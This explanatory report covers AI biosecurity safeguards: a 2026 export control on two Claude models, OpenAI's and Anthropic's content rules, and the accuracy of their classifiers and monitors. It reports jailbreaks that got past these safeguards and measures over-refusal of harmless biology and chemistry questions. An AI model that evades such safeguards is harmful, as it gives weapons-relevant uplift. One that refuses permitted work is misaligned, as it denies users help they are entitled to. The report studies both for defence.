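### Export controls on Claude in June 2026

Until 2026, export controls affected AI mainly through chips. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

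The order arrived on the evening of June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

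The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce responded with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

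The legal basis was also unusual. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had not previously treated a whole model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) The EAR define technology by reference to an item, but the letter named no controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

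Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that an export control on a frontier model might cover its weights, its dangerous outputs, or any access to it. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. Controlling access would affect everyone, and it is doubtful that access counts as an export.

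Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, as Mayer Brown notes, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was before Congress. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The article doubts this is enough, because a program's source code can also be partly reconstructed from the version that runs on a computer, yet BIS does not treat releasing that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

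Rozenshtein's remaining possibility, control of the outputs, matters most for a tutor. If an answer contains information necessary for a controlled item, the answer could itself be technology, whether a person or an AI wrote it. By the same logic, each answer could also qualify for the exclusions, so an explanation from a school textbook would stay uncontrolled. The June letter instead named the two models and made no distinction among their possible outputs.

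According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also plausibly have argued that its models were already "published". The exclusion for published material seems to fit models whose weights anyone can download better than a service whose owner keeps the weights private.

On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 three days later, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lifting the controls did not settle whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

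Nationality was a poor choice of boundary. The order required a licence for a Canadian to ask about a contract, but not for an American to try the reported bypass. Anthropic couldn't see users' nationality, so it couldn't restrict only the users the order covered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern, which would at least let developers know in advance what the government was worried about.

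### Should a system answer whatever is already public?

Anthropic's main defence in June was that the capability was already widely available. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. It has since proposed grading methods of bypassing a model's safeguards partly by "capability gain", or how far they take a user beyond existing tools.

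US and EU export controls have long exempted published information in nearly all cases, even when it is dangerous. Once a fact is in open libraries, keeping it from one reader does little to stop a determined person, but refusing to explain it hurts every pupil who asks. Harvard Law Review also connects this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

The argument is weaker when the pieces are public but the answer is not. Suppose the information someone needs is scattered across forty papers in three fields, and some of the papers are wrong. A library holds them all, but it doesn't pick out the reliable ones, fit them together or adapt the result to the person's equipment and skills. An AI system can do all of this in one conversation, which can provide uplift even if no sentence in the answer is new. Such an answer would fail under *WildSEEK*'s threshold.

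The law partly supports this view too. The firearm files show that readiness for use can matter even when the information is public. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. Under the US definition, technology is published once the technology itself has been made available to the public, and a combination that a model has just put together for the first time does not obviously meet that definition.

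But good teachers also select, combine and tailor information. A tutor chooses the right explanation, connects it with last week's lesson and adjusts it to the mistake a pupil has just made. A farm adviser has to tailor its advice to the crop and the soil. If tailoring alone made public information dangerous, nobody could run an AI tutor or farm adviser. Tailoring becomes a concern only when it helps to assemble something harmful, so a system still has to judge what an answer would help to produce.

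Public availability is a good reason for a school tutor to answer when a textbook or encyclopedia already contains the whole explanation and the pupil could easily find it there. The tutor adds convenience and perhaps clarity. Public availability is a poor reason to answer when someone wants a working procedure for a harmful result assembled from scattered sources, because the assembled procedure isn't public. Summaries of a single technical paper fall in between, since they don't combine sources but can make a difficult method much easier to follow.

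Comparing a model with other models, as Anthropic did, is fair to a company whose product the government has singled out, but it can't show that the other models are safe. If every company may release what its competitors' systems can already do, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In biology, where a mistake could be far worse than a minor software flaw, a government might reasonably also want to know whether that baseline is safe.

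## Where do AI companies say the line lies?

Export law exempts published facts and the weapons treaties permit teaching, but neither specifies which answers a company's model should give, so providers have written their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about theirs to compare, although OpenAI withholds details that could help someone evade them.

### OpenAI's three classes of biology

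OpenAI published its classification of biological content in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model released the next month, uses the same classes. They reflect a view of who might do harm. OpenAI is mainly concerned about novices who want to make or acquire a known biological threat, and also about experts who want to create or modify one. The most important classes are:

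- Biological weaponization: help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and considers unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology: help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user is developing a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology: general explanations and overviews that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory or computational research, or to acquire materials for high-risk work.

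OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning models to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. Both a student and a vaccine researcher can therefore get an explanation of how a virus spreads, but not a protocol. A separate model uses the same categories to decide which answers to show, and OpenAI also uses them to select accounts for human review.

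Refusing weaponization requests does little harm if OpenAI is right that almost nobody has a good reason to make them. OpenAI doesn't claim this about the high-risk class, which it acknowledges includes work on vaccines and treatments.

That class is also very wide if read literally. Yeast replicates itself, and a biology student who grows it is propagating it. In its description of low-risk content, OpenAI gives genetic engineering as an example of high-risk research, although high-school students were routinely working with recombinant DNA by 2004. Unless "biological agent" means only a dangerous one, only the words "meaningfully uplifting" exclude ordinary student lab work, and the published definition sets no threshold for meaningful uplift.

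In another respect the definition is too narrow, because it leaves out toxins, which do not replicate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists work on toxins as an example of restricted help, so the current rules evidently cover more than the 2025 wording.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

The rule for dual-use topics requires a model to answer part of a question, but OpenAI's earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the request implied about the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical information. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information was equally risky.

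Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced this method with "safe completions", an approach that evaluates the content of the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in one of three ways. It answers harmless requests in full. If the content is restricted but not forbidden, it gives a high-level answer without operational detail. If it cannot safely fulfil any part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

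The model then practises by producing answers and receiving a reward for each. One automated grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward, *r*, is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness receives 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way to reach the same goal, so a refusal that offers such help can get a higher reward than a bare one.

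OpenAI also changed its definition of an unsafe answer about wrongdoing. Its models used to refuse requests for advice or instructions, and requests that closely resembled them. The test is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all do this. In OpenAI's example, a model may describe car thieves' commonly known methods in broad terms but give nothing more specific. If a user announces a harmful aim, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

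Yuan and colleagues tested the method with 620 prompts related to biological risk, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was about as safe as the other and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Among the answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

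AI models graded those answers. In a separate test on illicit topics, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. But OpenAI recruited these reviewers for their record in general knowledge work and did not show them its policy. Their ratings are good evidence that people prefer partial answers to refusals, but they don't reliably show that a partial answer in biology leaves out the right details.

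OpenAI still uses this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" as the main safety measure. Refusals count as safe on this measure, so OpenAI separately tests how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

### Where an explanation becomes restricted help

In its July 2026 card, OpenAI gives three examples of dual-use help that it restricts: troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. In each case, the user already has an experiment, method or process and wants it to work better. OpenAI still allows a general explanation of respiratory viruses.

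OpenAI singles out this kind of help on the grounds that someone trying to cause severe harm would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. A textbook that explains a technique won't include a diagnosis of one person's failed attempt. The same concern about tailoring also weakens the argument from public availability, and it explains why OpenAI might restrict an answer that contains only published facts.

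The restriction hinders working biologists, because troubleshooting is much of what they would want from an AI system. It should affect pupils less. A pupil whose yeast has stopped growing needs troubleshooting too, but OpenAI's examples combine troubleshooting with a virus, a toxin or a restricted process. Neither the type of help nor the material would be enough on its own to restrict a request.

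In Anthropic's published example, its classifiers should allow recipes for mustard and block recipes for mustard gas. The line depends only on the material being made. A rule about level of detail would treat the two alike, because both are recipes.

### Anthropic's written constitution

The mustard example comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes how the company turns written rules into a filter. The company starts with a "constitution", here a list of principles that define which classes of content to allow and which to block. Claude then helps write many artificial requests and answers for each class. Anthropic varies them by translating them into other languages and imitating the style of known attempts to get past safeguards. It uses the results to train one classifier that checks users' requests and another that checks the model's answers.

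The constitution has to describe harmless classes too, because a classifier learns a boundary from examples on both sides of it. If all the harmful examples were about chemical weapons and all the harmless ones were about holidays and cooking, a classifier could separate them perfectly by learning to recognise chemistry, but it would then block the chemistry tutor's pupils. To learn the narrower distinction, it needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, such as ordinary chemistry homework, and someone has to specify them.

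Anthropic also trains the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. Even so, an early prototype refused too many harmless requests.

Because the rules are in ordinary language, Anthropic can move the line by editing the text and generating new examples. It rewrote its biology rules in August 2026, two months after it launched Fable 5.

### The companies' use of the five grounds

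OpenAI and Anthropic both consider subject, material, detail, purpose and identity, but they use them differently. OpenAI uses the subject to decide what to check. A fast classifier passes anything biological to a slower model for a closer look. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the subject alone was almost enough reason to refuse.

OpenAI is more explicit about detail, which it uses to separate its two dual-use classes. Anthropic also considered detail when it invited outsiders to attack its classifiers, counting a complete success only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI's published classes describe materials by kind of agent instead of listing organisms, while the mustard gas example names a particular weapon.

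To judge a user's purpose, OpenAI relies on what the user says they intend, and Anthropic has used signs of concealment, as when it cut off the suspected pathogen researchers. Both companies also verify some users. Under OpenAI's trusted access programme, vetted life-science organisations can get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system still blocks help with weaponization, which OpenAI thinks has no legitimate use.

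### How much a longer definition can settle

These rules work only if the people and models applying them interpret them the same way. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested whether longer definitions make interpretations more consistent. Their Cisco study covers harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, not biology.

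For each category, they merged a public description, reviewers' rulings on borderline cases and an existing classification prompt into one long document, which they also call a constitution. They compared this document with a one-paragraph definition derived from it. The constitution for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes rulings on borderline cases and worked examples with reasons. Readers label each conversation separately for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material that appears in the conversation. A single label would hide the difference between a refused request for a weapon, which would have harmful intent but no harmful content, and an overly detailed answer to an innocent student, which would have harmful content but no harmful intent.

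Berlin and Swanda gave the short and long definitions to six AI models, which labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category. They weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition of harassment, and in 1 with the long one. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for a smaller version of GPT-5.4.

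They also gave three AI models and three people the same long documents and compared their judgments of 392 conversations from a benchmark of harmful requests. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous about intent in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. For harassment, the figures were 43 for the people and 38 for the models.

Part of the gap may come from the rule that piracy counts as non-violent crime. Three out of four annotators did not flag a user who asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, and about 100 of the 392 conversations were similar. The annotators may have forgotten the rule or not thought of piracy as a crime.

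Berlin and Swanda argue that when models from different companies disagree after being given the same short definition, the definition is incomplete. They would rewrite it instead of letting the majority decide. Their results support this for many cases, since explicit rulings removed most of the disagreement. But the three strongest models still disagreed with one another 191 times when given the long documents. In most of the cases they checked by hand, each model relied on a different provision of the same document, and a human could reach a verdict only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Much of dual-use biology involves similar cases, so longer rules may help less there.

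In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that annotators can disagree because someone misunderstood the task, because the policy is ambiguous, or because they have different values. Clearer wording mainly addresses ambiguity. The researchers trained simple models to predict each annotator's labels from the concepts in a text, and found that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they put first. They also point out that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because making a vague policy precise often means choosing whose view it will follow.

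### A precise definition can be wrong

Agreement does not show that a definition is correct. A rule that never flagged anything would produce perfect agreement. Some of the improvement in Berlin and Swanda's study may come from flagging less. They instruct readers of their harassment document to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present.

The first version of that document had a reasonable-sounding exclusion for political criticism of public figures. On the benchmark, it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of harmless conversations but missed 65% of the harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. A later version still missed 48% of the harassment.

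Berlin and Swanda could find this mistake because people readily recognise harassment, and all four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26 missed cases. A similar mistake in a biology policy would be harder to find, because judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes expertise, and nobody can check the judgement by letting a user try. Even if every model applied a company's rule identically, the rule could still restrict the wrong things.

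### Grey areas and the choice to refuse too much

In its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, under "Policy Gray Areas", OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the line, particularly for dual-use technologies. It says its policy may therefore conflict with some experts' assessments and let some high-risk content through. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable because the policy erred on the side of caution and was more likely to refuse harmless questions.

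Testing found some evidence of that caution. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous material out of ChatGPT agent, and they also reported 25 cases where it seemed too cautious in safe conversations. Because the testers were looking for failures, this does not show how often ordinary users had the problem.

Erring toward refusal makes sense when it is unclear whether a request is dangerous, because missing a weapons request could be much worse than blocking a lesson. It helps less when experts disagree about the policy itself. If OpenAI classes a whole type of help as low-risk and some experts think it is dangerous, extra caution near the boundary will not catch requests for it. OpenAI's tests may not reveal such a mistake either. OpenAI had biology experts label the difficult examples for its monitoring model and calibrate their labels against each other,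 which makes the test more consistent but can hide how far the experts originally disagreed.

By July 2026, OpenAI's models had become much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. In OpenAI's tests without the separate monitoring system, its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4. Over the same period, unsafe answers rose from 4.5% to 8.9% on dual-use prompts and from 3.9% to 5.7% on the most severe prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar pattern on BioTIER, where the model answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones.

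These figures suggest that the model no longer clearly errs toward refusal. More of the caution now comes from OpenAI's monitoring system, which restricts higher-risk dual-use help that the model has not learned to refuse.

OpenAI has since made the model's refusals depend partly on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who have not applied for trusted access may therefore get different answers to the same dual-use question.

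## How accurately can a classifier sort questions by topic and danger?

Companies rely mainly on classifiers to apply these written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates for theirs, but the rates mean little unless readers know what test data the companies used.

### Topic first, then danger

OpenAI applied the two automated checks mentioned above to GPT-5's reasoning models. A fast topic classifier detects whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor assigns the answer to one of OpenAI's risk classes, or to none, which determines whether the user may see it. In each turn of a conversation, the checks run on the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

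Suppose a student asks the biology tutor why the flu vaccine changes every year. The topic classifier should flag the question because it is about biology. The reasoning monitor should then place the answer in the low-risk class, and the student should receive it without noticing either check. A question about football should never reach the monitor.

This saves money because the expensive monitor reads only the conversations that the topic classifier flags as biology. Flagging a football question by mistake wastes a little computing power, but if the classifier fails to recognise a dangerous conversation as biology, the monitor never reads it, and the main remaining protection is the chat model's own training to refuse. It therefore makes sense to let the topic classifier flag too much.

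### Precision, recall and F1

The usual measures use the counts of true positives (TP, correctly flagged items), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of target items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything, but if one item in 100 is harmful, its precision will be 0.01. F1 combines the two measures and is high only when both are high, so this classifier's F1 is about 0.02. A provider worried about weapons would not give precision and recall equal weight, as F1 does.

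OpenAI published these results in GPT-5's system card in August 2025:

| Classifier | What it separates | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Uplifting dual-use or weaponization content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

The figures were already slightly old, because OpenAI had measured them for ChatGPT agent and did not retest the classifiers when it reused them for GPT-5. About 26 of every 100 conversations that the topic classifier flagged were not about biology, which did little harm. About 35 of every 100 that the reasoning monitor flagged did not belong in the restricted classes, and those errors can leave a user without an answer. OpenAI had deliberately favoured recall and warned that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

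The monitor's test was also deliberately hard, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. A monitor that misses 16% of such cases probably misses a smaller share of plainly worded requests for a weapon.

### Why the two recalls cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply 0.960 by 0.838 and conclude that the whole system catches about 80% of dangerous conversations. For a single piece of text that has to pass both checks, the correct formula is:

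P(caught) = P(topic flag, given danger) × P(danger flag, given danger and a topic flag)

OpenAI published neither of these probabilities. The 0.960 is the topic classifier's recall for biology conversations in general, not for dangerous ones. Dangerous conversations might be easier to recognise as biology, because detailed laboratory help contains many technical terms, or harder, because some users disguise what they want. The 0.838 comes from a collection of hard cases, not from the dangerous conversations that the topic classifier would pass on in ordinary use. The system also checks a conversation at several points, so it may flag an answer even if it missed the question.

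### Later results for the whole system

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reported the combined recall of both stages. For biology, it was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. For cybersecurity, it was 80.6% overall. OpenAI had also changed the first stage, which for the two more capable GPT-5.6 models includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations. A flag from any topic classifier now sends the text to the monitor.

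The overall figure for biology is higher than the other two, presumably because the system gets credit for flagging either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if all three figures cover the same conversations, the system tends to miss the prompt and the answer in the same conversations. If the misses were unrelated, checking both would let through about 1.3% of the dangerous conversations (12.3% of prompts times 10.3% of answers), but the system missed 5.2%.

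These results don't show how much the system improved after GPT-5, because the 94.8% recall is for the whole system on a different test set. That set mixed borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigations team and synthetic examples. OpenAI also didn't report precision this time, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless questions the system flagged. In a separate early test, with tasks that stood in for novel biological threats, the safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts.

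In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the same two-stage system and the same mix of test cases, and rates the reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's. It also reports an outside test by SecureBio, which ran BioTIER on Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol, which means it refused more than four times as many of them.

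Sol's 66.2% is far below the 94.8% in OpenAI's own test of its monitoring system. Some of the gap may come from the tests using different standards. SecureBio decided which requests deserved a refusal in its test, while OpenAI's monitor follows OpenAI's taxonomy, so a system could apply OpenAI's policy accurately and still score badly on SecureBio's test.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what the classifiers add. With OpenAI's system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

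### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are the pair of request and answer filters described above. They screen for dangerous content without first sorting by topic.

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token *n* where this estimate passes a threshold *τ*:

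p(harmful | tokens 1 to *n*) > *τ*

Stopping is final, so an answer that sounds alarming early on is cut off even if its ending would have been harmless. Anthropic began the classifier's training by scoring its estimate at each token separately, then gradually moved to scoring the highest estimate so far, since one high estimate is enough to end an answer.

When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past.

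Anthropic then built an improved version to block chemical-weapons information. It wrote a much longer list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds, used more varied training data and switched to a smaller model to save computing power. In automated tests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Running Claude with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

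Training data from the harmless categories improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. Anthropic limited how many harmless conversations the system could block, and it chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry more reliably can use a lower blocking threshold without exceeding the limits, so it catches more attacks.

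Anthropic decided how many false positives it would tolerate, then maximised recall within those limits. It set the limits using two public collections of prompts: WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals. On WildChat conversations with several turns, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. OpenAI has said only that it gave priority to recall for GPT-5.

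Anthropic also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier. These alternatives had more than the 23.7% overhead, stopped fewer jailbreaks and added more refusals. For its next system, Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic developed probes and a two-stage design.

### When almost every question is harmless

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.38%, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. In a hypothetical service with one million biology conversations, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier with 96% recall and that false-positive rate would flag 96 of the harmful conversations and about 3,800 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 96 / (96 + 3,800), or about 2.5%, so roughly 39 of every 40 flags would be false alarms.

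For any recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and share of harmful conversations *q* (the prevalence):

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The table changes one part of the example at a time. All the cases are hypothetical, and each assumes one million conversations.

| Case | Harmful conversations | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
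| Starting case | 100 | 96% | 0.38% | 96 | 3,800 | 2.5% |
| Harm ten times rarer | 10 | 96% | 0.38% | about 10 | 3,800 | 0.25% |
| Harm ten times more common | 1,000 | 96% | 0.38% | 960 | 3,800 | 20% |
| Half of all conversations harmful | 500,000 | 96% | 0.38% | 480,000 | 1,900 | 99.6% |
| Higher threshold for blocking | 100 | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Lower threshold for blocking | 100 | 99% | 2% | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

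The classifier is the same in the first four cases, but its precision ranges from 0.25% to 99.6%. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will see 99.6%, while a school whose pupils almost never ask anything dangerous will get a figure closer to 0.25%, or lower.

Raising the threshold in the example blocks about 3,300 fewer harmless conversations but lets 16 more harmful ones through. Lowering it catches 3 more harmful conversations but blocks about 16,200 more harmless ones. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends on what those 3 conversations could have led to, which the classifier's statistics don't measure. For half its flags to be correct at 96% recall, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

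A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the starting case, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, but among the flagged ones it is about one in 40. A slower, more thorough monitor could check those 3,896 conversations at little cost. If it correctly flagged 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 190 harmless conversations would remain flagged, a precision of about 31%. Adding the monitor would mean missing 10 more harmful conversations, because both classifiers would have to flag a conversation for it to be caught.

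The precision a provider needs also depends on what happens after a flag. A provider might accept many false alarms if the only result is a blocked answer, but suspending 39 innocent users to stop one guilty one would be hard to defend. OpenAI involves experts on biological threats in its human reviews of suspicious accounts, which can end in a ban.

### Why different tests give different error rates

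The 0.38% in the example is probably too low for a biology or chemistry tutor. Anthropic measured it on conversations about every subject, and a classifier for chemical weapons has little trouble with a request for a cover letter. Anthropic also tested the same classifiers on harmless chemistry, with these results:

- On chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam for AI models, they wrongly flagged 1.5%.
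- In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused.
- On chemistry questions from GPQA, an exam written at graduate level, they wrongly flagged 26%.

At the 3.4% rate, the hypothetical service would flag about 34,000 harmless conversations, and its precision would fall to 0.3%. The classifier might do better in a school tutoring service, where questions are simpler, but a research chemist could find it nearly unusable. Anthropic attributes the GPQA result mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

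Borderline cases make a classifier look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a test of hard cases, but the GPT-5 system card doesn't give the share of examples that were dangerous. If half were, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. That rate should be much lower for ordinary questions, such as a student's question about photosynthesis. Hard cases are still useful for comparing two versions of a monitor, since both versions would get nearly all the easy questions right.

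Developers can get a realistic false-positive rate from ordinary traffic, but they can learn almost nothing about recall from it. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. Developers therefore measure recall on attacks they have collected or invented, and false positives on everyday conversations. When a company reports both figures for one classifier, the figures usually describe its behaviour with two very different groups of users.

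OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult prompts it uses to test its models do not represent average traffic. To estimate ordinary rates before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automated grader to label the results. One forecast was that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method measures the model's answers, not the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI cautions that the grader may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The base-rate problem applies here too, because even a few wrong labels can distort the estimate when violations are very rare.

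Live use differs from both kinds of test because people learn what gets past the classifier. In February 2025, Anthropic opened its chemical-weapons classifiers to the public for a week-long challenge. Nobody got past them on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them using a single method for every question. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses as they appeared.

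Outside tests of GPT-5 also gave mixed results. OpenAI reviewed 60 reported jailbreaks from a public competition and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not really harmful. But the UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor, found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching the jailbreak when it published the system card, and said that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags.

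These attacks matter more than they appear to from the average miss rate, because making a weapon would probably take many good answers. Anthropic gives a simplified example of a 50-step process in which an attacker gets full detail at 60% of steps and partial detail at the rest. The attacker is about 100,000 times less likely to finish than with an unguarded model. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and Anthropic doesn't present it as an estimate. An attacker who finds one method that works on most questions doesn't face a separate risk of failure at each step, so both companies concentrate on finding such methods before anyone else does.

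Providers also have trouble counting the harmful conversations a classifier misses in live use. They can check precision by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but the misses are among the unflagged ones. In the hypothetical service, 4 of about 996,000 unflagged conversations would be harmful, so a reviewer reading at random would go through roughly 249,000 conversations for each one found. Investigating suspicious accounts is a more practical way to find misses.

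## Do a model's internal signals show a clearer line?

Most of the classifiers described so far work on text, either the user's question or the model's answer. A developer can also examine the numbers that the model computes while producing the answer. If these numbers differed reliably between harmless and dangerous requests about the same subject, a developer could use them to decide cases that the wording leaves unclear.

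### What a probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, and later layers use them to compute what the model will write next.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

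score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

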